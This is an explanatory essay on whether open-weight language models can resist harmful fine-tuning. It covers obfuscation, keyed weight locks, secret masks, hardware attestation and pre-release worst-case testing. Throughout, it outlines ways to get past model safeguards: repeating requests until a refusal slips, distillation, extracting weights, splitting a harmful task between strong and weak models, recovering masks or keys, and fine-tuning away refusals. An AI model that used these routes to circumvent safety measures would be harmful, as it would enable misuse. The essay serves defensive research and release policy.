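Cryptographers call this kind of concealment obfuscation. An obfuscator turns a program $P$ into another program $P'$ that computes the same function but is unintelligible. Under the strongest common definition, virtual black-box obfuscation, the code of $P'$ must be no more informative than a sealed box. For every efficient attacker $A$ who reads the code, there must be an efficient program $S$ that gets equivalent results just by choosing inputs and observing outputs:

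$$A(P') \approx S^{P}$$

Here $S^P$ means that $S$ can query $P$ but has no access to its code, and $\approx$ means that no efficient test can tell the two results apart.

The definition of obfuscation doesn't require hiding what a program outputs. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, gives the example of a program that prints its author's credit card number when the input is 0. The program will still print the number after any obfuscation. If the number appears only in a comment in the code, obfuscation should hide it.

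*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) proves that no obfuscator can meet this definition for every program, a result first published in 2001. The main idea uses two programs that share two secret random 128-bit strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Program $C$ outputs $\beta$ if its input is $\alpha$, and 0 otherwise. Program $D$ takes another program as input, runs it on $\alpha$, and outputs 1 if the result is $\beta$.

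Someone who has the code of $C$, however scrambled, can feed it to $D$ and get 1, whereas a dummy that always outputs 0 would make $D$ output 0. But someone who can only query the programs can't tell $C$ from the dummy without guessing a secret string, and a billion guesses at $\alpha$ would succeed with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-30}$. So the code reveals something that queries don't. Barak and colleagues extend the idea to single programs. Queries reveal almost nothing about the source code of these programs, but an attacker can reconstruct all of it from any equivalent program.

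The theorem also holds for obfuscators that only approximately preserve a program's outputs. Under widely believed assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard, it holds even for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which resemble simple neural networks. So no general tool can turn every network into a black box. But the theorem doesn't rule out obfuscating a particular language model. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether obfuscation is possible for a restricted class of programs that includes useful ones.

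### A weaker kind of obfuscation

Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient attacker can tell their obfuscated versions apart. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) proves that this is possible for all polynomial-size circuits, provided that four mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

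This would be enough to protect some knowledge. Suppose a model contains a dangerous answer but never outputs it, whatever the input, and a second model of the same size gives exactly the same outputs without containing the answer. An attacker who could extract the answer from the obfuscated first model could tell it apart from the obfuscated second model, which the definition rules out. Obfuscation would therefore protect the answer as well as removing it would. The developer wouldn't need to know how to build the second model, because the guarantee only requires that one exists.

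The guarantee doesn't cover a capability that is also needed for permitted work. Removing that capability would change the model's outputs, so no equivalent clean model exists. The guarantee also doesn't cover a model that almost always refuses, such as the earlier model with one switch, which still answered 7 requests in 1,000.

Nobody can obfuscate a language model in this way today. The only implementation Barak knew of when he wrote his survey, mostly in 2014, turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into a 31-gigabyte program. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), which proposes a way to protect commercial models, cites an estimate for obfuscating a function that checks whether 32 bits are all 1. The process would take 23.5 minutes and produce an 11.6-gigabyte program that takes 77 seconds to run. A language model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for every token, each equivalent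 to many logic gates. An obfuscated model would also have no ordinary weights for honest developers to fine-tune.

### What a sealed model still gives away

If a developer overcame these obstacles and published a model whose weights revealed nothing, the model would resemble one that a company runs on its own servers, except that nobody could monitor requests, limit their number or ban a user.

The simplest attack is to repeat the request. If a model answers a harmful request with a probability of 0.0067, as the model with one switch did, 1,000 independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one answer. Real models often refuse less reliably than this, as tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by Tamirisa and colleagues showed. If a model doesn't refuse but lacks a fact, the attacker can supply it in the prompt.

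The attacker can also distil the model by training a second model on its outputs. If the attacker holds the second model's weights, the first model's protection against fine-tuning doesn't matter. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites Kaunismaa et al. (2026) as evidence that even a safeguarded model's outputs may help train harmful capabilities. In experiments on password-locked models, good demonstrations unlocked more than weak ones, which suggests why a strong model's outputs would be especially useful. But the locked models already had the skills. A second model that lacks a skill may need far more examples, and it may be too small to learn everything the first can do.

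Rosati and colleagues' defence, SpecDef, raises curvature, and its threat model excludes attackers with the resources to distil a model. The exclusion is reasonable, since SpecDef leaves the model's outputs almost unchanged and so can't affect what a student model learns from them. But it means that a long recovery time, even a proven one, doesn't set a minimum on the resources needed to get the capability by another route.

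An attacker can sometimes work out a model's weights from its outputs. If a linear model has 1,000 inputs, an attacker can learn all its weights in 1,000 queries by switching on one input at a time. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) recovers the weights of some nonlinear networks with methods similar to those for breaking ciphers. This attack fails if the model adds noise to its computation or returns only a label, and it doesn't show that anyone could recover billions of weights from a chat model's text. Obfuscation could not prevent the attack, because it uses only the answers to queries, which even a perfect black box returns.

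Finally, an attacker can combine a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that doesn't. Suppose a harmful task has five steps, and only one of them looks harmful on its own. The weak model completes each step with a probability of 0.5, and the strong model would complete each with a probability of 0.95 but refuses the harmful-looking one. If success on each step is independent, the chances of completing the task are:

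| Models used | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | $0.5^5$ | 3% |
| Strong model for four steps, weak model for one | $0.95^4 \times 0.5$ | 41% |
| Strong model alone, if it did not refuse | $0.95^5$ | 77% |

The numbers are invented, and the combination works only if someone can divide the task into innocent-looking parts. It would help an attacker much less if the strong model refused the hardest step. But in this example the strong model does only permitted work, so better refusals wouldn't help the defender unless the model also refused honest users who need the same four steps.

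An attacker can therefore always obtain whatever a usable model does on request. This may be very little if the model only sorts photographs, but it is a great deal if the model writes code and explains science.

### Capabilities behind a secret key

Cryptography can protect a skill much better if the public never uses it. Suppose a developer trains a set of add-on weights that give a model a restricted skill, encrypts them with a random 128-bit key, and publishes them with the model. The download contains the skill, but an attacker who tried $10^{18}$ keys per second would need about 5 trillion years on average to find the right one. Gradient descent wouldn't help, because a nearly correct key is as useless as any other wrong key.

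In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) build access control into the model. Their key is a list of swaps that rearranges about 5% of the weights by exchanging parts of one layer with matching parts of another. The weights work as an ordinary public model until someone uses the key to reorder them, which gives the model extra capabilities.

The developer has to plan for both arrangements from the start, because rearranging the weights of a finished model destroys it. During pretraining, the developer trains both arrangements on the same public text but updates the movable weights only through the keyed one, so the public model learns to rely on the other 95% of the weights. The developer then trains the movable weights on private data in the keyed arrangement, with a penalty for any change in the public model's predictions.

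El Feghali and colleagues tested this on models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. The keyed version of the larger model learned Spanish, while the public version's Spanish did not improve. The keyed version of the smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly, but the public version could recall none. The pretraining overhead can be as low as 5%, though a tiered model also needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary one on public text.

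They then attacked the lock by fine-tuning the public version on half of the biographies. It learned those but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. This is better protection than a password in the prompt, where training on a few examples tends to unlock the rest. But the test favours the defence, because the biographies are unrelated facts. An attacker who wanted a skill such as Spanish could train the public model on other Spanish text without opening the lock. At best, the lock leaves that attacker no better off than someone starting from a model that never learned the skill.

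Knowing part of the key didn't help much either, since recall of the biographies stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps. But the loss could still be informative when recall is zero. If each correct swap lowered the loss even slightly, an attacker might recover the key piece by piece. Even a simple test of weight sizes gave some indication of which weights were movable, though not of how to rearrange them. El Feghali and colleagues did not test a structured search for the key, and they say they offer no cryptographic proof of security.

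Encrypting an add-on would provide a stronger guarantee than rearrangement, and the developer could publish the encrypted add-on and withhold only its 16-byte key. El Feghali and colleagues favour rearrangement partly because their key is hundreds or thousands of times smaller than an add-on with similar performance, but the encryption key is smaller still.

Either kind of lock can protect only skills that ordinary users don't need. If the public model has to check users' code, for example, a lock can't protect its ability to find security flaws. Giving every programmer the key would defeat its purpose, because one leaked copy would open the lock for everyone, and the developer can't recall files people have already downloaded. A key is more useful for a skill like advanced virology, which a few vetted researchers need and everyone else can do without. For the public, the result is much like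 filtering, but the developer doesn't have to train a separate model for the researchers.

Some locks make the whole model unusable without a key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes one in which the developer alters a small set of sensitive weights and the key restores them. This can deter theft, but it doesn't address misuse of a model that the public is meant to run.

### Keeping the important weights secret

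*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Private Mask Pre-Training, in which the developer publishes every weight but doesn't reveal which ones hold what the model learned during pretraining.

After a short warm-up, once the set of the 70% of weights with the largest gradients has become stable, the developer records those weights in a list called the mask. The main pretraining run changes only these weights, and the other 30% keep their random initial values. An outsider who fine-tunes the model in the usual way will change both groups. Wang and colleagues argue that this disrupts the model, because the trained weights have adapted to the fixed values of the others. An authorised user receives the mask and trains only the weights it lists.

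They support this with a theorem about a single small training step. It assumes that the pretraining loss is fairly flat in the directions of the trained weights and curves upward in the directions of the frozen ones. They claim that a step of size $\eta$ that also moves the frozen weights will, on average, raise the pretraining loss by at least $c\eta^2$ for some positive $c$.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the assumption. Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$, where $y$ is a frozen weight with a value of 0. The loss curves upward in $y$, as the theorem requires. But if the new data resemble the pretraining data, a step with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 moves $y$ to 0.1 and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405. The frozen weights were never trained, so changing them may easily lower the loss. This effect is proportional to $\eta$ and, according to the proof sketch, can have either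 sign. For small steps, it outweighs the $\eta^2$ term that the theorem relies on. The theorem also concerns the pretraining loss, so even a correct version wouldn't show that the attacker fails to learn the restricted task.

The experiments do show some resistance. The table gives the accuracy of a 1.1-billion-parameter model on three harmless language tasks, before and after ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights without the mask.

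| Task | Accuracy from guessing | Before, ordinary model | Before, masked model | After, ordinary model | After, masked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive | 50% | 50.7% | 50.8% | 83.1% | 76.0% |
| Judging whether a text answers a question | 50% | 50.6% | 50.7% | 79.4% | 63.8% |
| Judging how two sentences are logically related | 33% | 36.8% | 32.8% | 71.2% | 59.5% |

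The masked model still made 78% of the ordinary model's gain on the first and third tasks, and 45% on the second. Trying three learning rates and training for longer did not close the gap. But Wang and colleagues base their conclusion that masking preserves the model's abilities on scores from before fine-tuning, which are barely distinguishable from guessing. Their training settings show that pretraining used about 164 million tokens, or 0.15 per parameter, whereas El Feghali and colleagues used 100 per parameter. With so little pretraining, neither model had much ability to preserve. The masked model may also learn less from fine-tuning simply because it is a worse model.

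An attacker who inferred the mask could fine-tune the model as an authorised user does. Wang and colleagues report that fine-tuning with the mask generally works at least as well as training without it, and clearly better on some tasks. They argue that someone who doesn't know what pattern to expect can't infer the mask from gradients, because the gradients of trained and frozen weights overlap in size. But their comparison leaves out gradients close to zero, which come mostly from frozen weights. The method is also public, so an attacker could train a small masked model to learn what pattern to expect.

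They did not test an attacker who tries to estimate the mask, and such an attacker may not need all of it. Fine-tuning often works with a small share of a model's weights, so finding some weights that almost certainly belong to the mask might be enough. This makes the mask a weaker secret than a cryptographic key, which is useless to an attacker who doesn't know nearly all of it.

### Locks that depend on hardware

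Weight locking, despite its name, involves no secret key. *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking* (Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou et al., 2026) applies the method behind SpecDef to Evo-1, a model that learns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Developers of such models often leave the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Karatzikos and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can easily undo this omission, since viral sequences are abundantly available. Filtered genomic models therefore get little of the protection that a scarcity of good data may give filtered language models.

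The lock was tested against ordinary fine-tuning, training a small number of added weights, and splitting matrices into two, three or five factors. Matrix splitting is the most important test because it is the attack behind Rosati and colleagues' limit theorem. The attacker has all the locked weights, so a lock that stops only the other methods would fail against one who understands how the lock works.

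A developer could use hardware attestation to keep the weights hidden from an attacker even when the model runs on the attacker's computer. Attestation lets a chip prove to a remote server which software it is running. The developer would publish encrypted weights and send the key only to chips running approved software, which would decrypt the weights in protected memory and block any training. The protection depends on the chip withstanding physical tampering by its owner.

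It would also take away most of the freedom that open weights give users. They couldn't inspect the weights, adapt them freely or run the model on other hardware, and the developer could stop issuing keys. Other designs keep more of this freedom. *SLIP-SEC* splits each layer's weights between a trusted party and an untrusted computer, so neither the model nor most of the computing has to stay in one place, but users depend on the trusted party every time they run the model. Huang and colleagues, whose gate blocks gradients from harmful examples, would protect only a small part of the weights, assuming that replacing or retraining that part takes an attacker substantially more resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

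Even perfect hardware can't stop a user from asking the model questions and training another model on the answers. It could limit how many questions a user asks, which obfuscated software can't do by itself because the user can always start a fresh copy. But enforcing that limit requires the kind of control a company already has when it runs the model on its own servers.

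## Whether the goal is coherent

An attacker can get whatever a usable model provides on request, and many of those requests look innocent. Some critics conclude that "cannot be fine-tuned toward harm" doesn't describe a property a model could have, because whether an output is harmful depends on who uses it and for what.

### Harm the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known case for this view in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Someone who wants to spread disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist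 would ask while growing cells in a laboratory are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. None of these users needs to get around a safeguard or fine-tune the model.

The argument has a simple mathematical core. Suppose a share $q$ of the people who send a particular request intend harm. The model receives the same words from all of them, so it has to treat them all alike. If helping a malicious user does harm $H$ and helping an honest one does good $B$, refusing is better only when

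$$qH > (1-q)B$$

If one email request in 1,000 is for phishing, refusing them all is worthwhile only if a phishing email does more than 999 times as much harm as an ordinary email does good. A more capable model can't do better, because the request doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two kinds of user apart.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They first listed nonconsensual intimate images too, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. They still think a developer could reasonably block all nude images, but not all emails. In terms of the inequality, $H$ is much larger relative to $B$ for nude images than for emails.

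The essay concerns the use of models, but the reasoning extends to training. A gradient update depends only on the weights, the data and the optimiser's settings. If a marketing firm and a fraudster fine-tune the same weights on the same persuasive emails in the same way, they get the same model, so no defence in the weights could stop the fraudster and allow the firm.

### Restricting a task instead of a harm

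Defenders can accept all of this, because their methods restrict tasks. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lets the defender define harm and acknowledges that any definition will be contentious. It also places its work within domain authorization, a broader programme that limits the subjects a model can work on. The same methods could restrict medical, legal or financial work that isn't harmful in itself. The time an attack takes to teach a model to answer questions about virus engineering depends on the weights and the attack, not on who runs it. The objection therefore applies to harm but not to resistance. How much harm is prevented by resistance on a given task varies by domain.

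In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to the essay, Cullen (2024) argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

Biology is the defenders' main candidate for a domain narrow enough to isolate. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines (2026), which develops open-weight models itself, hypothesizes that a developer can leave out much of the dangerous knowledge because it comes from particular documents. O'Brien and colleagues hold a similar view. The company concedes that a capable model might infer what the developer removed, and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary knowledge.

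The boundary around dangerous knowledge could also be in the wrong place. If the hard part of making a biological weapon is the laboratory work, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then removing papers about pathogens leaves much of the useful help intact. OpenAI's tests for biological risk give their argument some support. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested the company's open-weight model gpt-oss on four internal benchmarks, which included finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and explaining failed experiments. The safety-trained model refused a substantial share of the questions on only one benchmark. A biologist could have good reasons to ask most of the questions that OpenAI uses to detect danger.

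### Three demands that can conflict

The developer of an open-weight model usually wants it to keep its useful capabilities, honest users to be able to fine-tune it, and nobody to be able to fine-tune it for harm. These goals conflict when a harmful task is made up of permitted ones.

Suppose that breaking into a computer system takes two skills, finding a flaw in a program and writing code that triggers it. Programmers who test their own software need both. Suppose also that a released model succeeds at each skill half the time, independently, so it completes a break-in 25% of the time. If a company then fine-tunes the model on the company's own software until it succeeds at each skill 90% of the time, it will complete a break-in 81% of the time, although the training data contained nothing harmful.

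If the developer kept that probability below 0.5, the model could not exceed about 0.71 on both skills at once, since $0.71^2 \approx 0.5$. Honest users would lose much of the improvement they had trained for. A better defence wouldn't help, because the harmful ability is the two permitted abilities used together.

The conflict is much milder if the harmful task needs a skill that permitted work doesn't. Suppose the break-in needs a third skill that honest users never train, at which the model succeeds 5% of the time. After the same honest fine-tuning, the probability of a break-in is $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.05$, or about 4%. The developer can make the third skill hard to train without restricting the other two.

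A linear model shows how the conflict sharpens as tasks overlap. Suppose the permitted task improves as the weights move in direction $p$ and the harmful task improves as they move in direction $h$. Both directions have length 1, and $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Imagine a perfect defence that blocks all movement except along $p$, which it has to leave open for honest users. An attacker can still train on the permitted task, and moving a distance $s$ along $p$ improves the harmful task by $\rho s$. To gain as much as one unit of movement along $h$ would have given, the attacker has to move $1/\rho$ units:

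| Overlap between tasks ($\rho$) | Distance the attacker must train |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 units |
| 0.5 | 2 units |
| 0.1 | 10 units |
| 0 | No distance is enough |

With an overlap of 0.9, even a perfect defence adds only 11% to the attacker's work. Real defences will do worse, because an attacker who has the weights can also attack the block itself.

In computer security, the skills needed for harmful and harmless work seem to overlap heavily. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on hacking challenges, most of its remaining failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Anyone building a legitimate software agent would want to train away these faults, which might also make the model a better hacker. Wallace and colleagues note that harmless fine-tuning could produce dangerous abilities as a by-product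 in this way.

Some defences avoid the conflict by giving up one of the demands. Filtering gives up the capability within the filtered domain. SpecDef blocks all training, including honest fine-tuning, and Private Mask Pre-Training aims to do the same to anyone who lacks the mask, so neither has to tell honest training from harmful training. Giving up trainability is a coherent choice, and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* makes trainability optional. But a model that nobody can retrain can still be put to every harmful use it had at release, including writing phishing emails.

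TAR is meant to meet all three demands, but its test of legitimate fine-tuning used economics, which presumably overlaps very little with biosecurity. A harder test would be to fine-tune the biosecurity model for vaccine research and then check whether the restricted knowledge had come back.

### The three readings tested

The claim that harmful fine-tuning is impossible however much an attacker spends is coherent, but it is false of every open-weight model, because someone with enough compute can always train a new model. Limiting the claim to a particular family of attacks can make it true, but then it no longer covers every attack someone could pay for.

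Resistance up to a budget is coherent once the developer names the restricted task, the attack family $\mathfrak{A}$, the budget $b$ and the threshold $\phi$ for success. The claim then has the form

$$\min_{\mathcal{A} \in \mathfrak{A}} \{\text{cost}(\mathcal{A}) : f(\mathcal{A}(\theta)) \ge \phi\} > b$$

where $f$ measures performance on the restricted task after the attack. This is either true or false of a given set of weights, even if nobody can prove which. Without the budget or the threshold, it is neither.

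The remaining reading requires harmful fine-tuning to take as many resources as training a model from scratch. This is coherent too, but training from scratch is usually the wrong comparison. An attacker who finds one model hard to retrain is unlikely to build another from scratch when other developers' models are free to download. Once retraining the defended model takes more resources than using one of those, further resistance doesn't hinder the attacker.

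### What a defence adds when attackers have alternatives

Let $C_u$ be the cost of getting the restricted capability from the undefended model, $C_d$ the cost of getting it from the defended one, and $A$ the cost of the best alternative, such as fine-tuning another model or hiring an expert. An attacker who takes the cheapest route faces

$$\text{added barrier} = \min(C_d, A) - \min(C_u, A)$$

Suppose the undefended model costs $100 to retrain, the defended model costs $50,000, and another model would provide the same capability for $2,000. The added barrier is then

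$$\min(50{,}000,\ 2{,}000) - \min(100,\ 2{,}000) = 2{,}000 - 100 = 1{,}900$$

or $1,900. A developer who compared only the two versions of its own model would report a gain of $49,900, about 26 times as much. These figures are invented, and the next table varies the alternative while keeping the other two costs the same.

| Best alternative | Its cost | Added barrier |
|---|---|---|
| An equally capable undefended model | $100 | $0 |
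| A model that needs more work | $2,000 | $1,900 |
| Nothing cheaper than the defended model | $50,000 or more | $49,900 |

The first and last rows show a coordination problem. Suppose two developers release equally capable undefended models, and attackers have no other option. If one developer adds the defence, attackers use the other model and the barrier doesn't change. If both add it, the barrier rises by $49,900. Each developer could correctly conclude that its own defence would achieve nothing, and both would leave it out.

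Considering only the risk that each release adds can also justify a series of releases that together add much more. If every new open model is 5% more capable than the best existing one, each adds little, but ten in a row raise capability by 63%. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk.

The formula also treats $C_d$ as a cost that every attacker pays. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of attacker, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. It notes that a professional team can remove a model's defences and republish it for the other attackers to use. If 500 people use a version that cost $50,000 to produce, the cost is $100 each, the same as the undefended model would have cost them.

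An attacker's alternatives also change over time. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend judging a release by the risk it adds to that of existing technology, and reported in 2024 that open models' ability to automate the search for software flaws added little risk. That judgment may not hold for today's strongest models. As Thinking Machines recounts, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. If a developer published the weights of the first open model with that ability, an attacker might have no easy alternative to it, and making it resistant to harmful fine-tuning would be worth far more.

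Attackers who switch to an alternative may also be harder to watch. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to open models without providing supervised alternatives moves activity to places with less oversight. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees used prohibited AI tools. This shows that people evade restrictions on access, but not how often an attacker who fails with one model moves to another. Honest developers can also switch, and the formula leaves out the burden on them if a defended model is hard to adapt.

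### The comparison in practice

Wallace and colleagues used this kind of comparison in their study of gpt-oss. Before OpenAI released the model in August 2025, they fine-tuned it to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who could gather specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

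They fixed the attacker's budget and compared capabilities, whereas the formula fixes a capability and compares costs. If $S$ is the score an attacker can reach with the new model and $S_A$ the score with the best alternative, the release adds

$$\max(S, S_A) - S_A$$

In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the four internal benchmarks and lower on the other three. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. On four external tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

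In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Without hints, none of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available but would not advance them substantially. OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of these findings.

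Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was. But they used small training sets and simple tools, and a more determined attacker might have got further, so the comparison may instead understate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that developers have little incentive to build the strongest possible attack on their own product. OpenAI partly answered this worry by using its most effective internal training methods, but it ran most of the tests itself and also decided whether to release the model.

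The study gives no reason to think that gpt-oss resists fine-tuning. Fine-tuning removed nearly all its refusals without harming its general ability. OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of some biological data in pretraining, but gpt-oss did no worse in biology than o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which the company hadn't reduced that data. In terms of the formula, the case for release rested on a cheap alternative rather than a high $C_d$, so it depended on which other models existed in the summer of 2025.

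Thinking Machines made a similar comparison before releasing its Inkling models in 2026. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than open models already available. This test was less demanding because the fine-tuning removed refusals but, as the company describes it, did not train the models to be more skilled in dangerous subjects.

### What developers would have to show

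To manage the risks of open models, researchers have recently proposed that developers gather this kind of evidence before release. Tse and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary. They want developers to judge a model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could extract from it, and to compare the result with existing tools and models. They also recommend testing again after any material change to the training, the tools or the form of release, and reporting more uncertainty about the remaining risk than for a closed model, because safeguards may not survive further training.

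The framework sorts models into three zones. A green-zone model's risks would be acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, so it doesn't need fine-tuning resistance and its developer can publish the weights. The developer restricts access to a yellow-zone model or widens it in stages, and suspends the release of a red-zone model. Reliable resistance could in principle move a model from yellow to green, but Tse and colleagues judge that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of possible changes to the weights.

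Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened access more widely, and published the weights last. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had earlier proposed a similar approach, in which developers open a model's weights only when they have credible evidence that the risks can be controlled. Thinking Machines wants developers to choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports at each stage, and treats fine-tuning on the company's own servers as a step between ordinary access and published weights.

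Under these proposals, whether a model's weights are safe enough to publish depends on more than fine-tuning tests. Tse and colleagues argue that the acceptable level of risk also depends on how well a society can withstand misuse, for example through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. The same weights could therefore be safe enough to publish in one year and not in another, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor argue about safety in general.

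The proposals are less specific about how much resistance would be enough. Tse and colleagues recommend judging capability, likely attackers, conditions of use and society's defences together, but they don't set an attacker's budget that a safeguard must withstand. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one release stage to the next, or what should halt the process.
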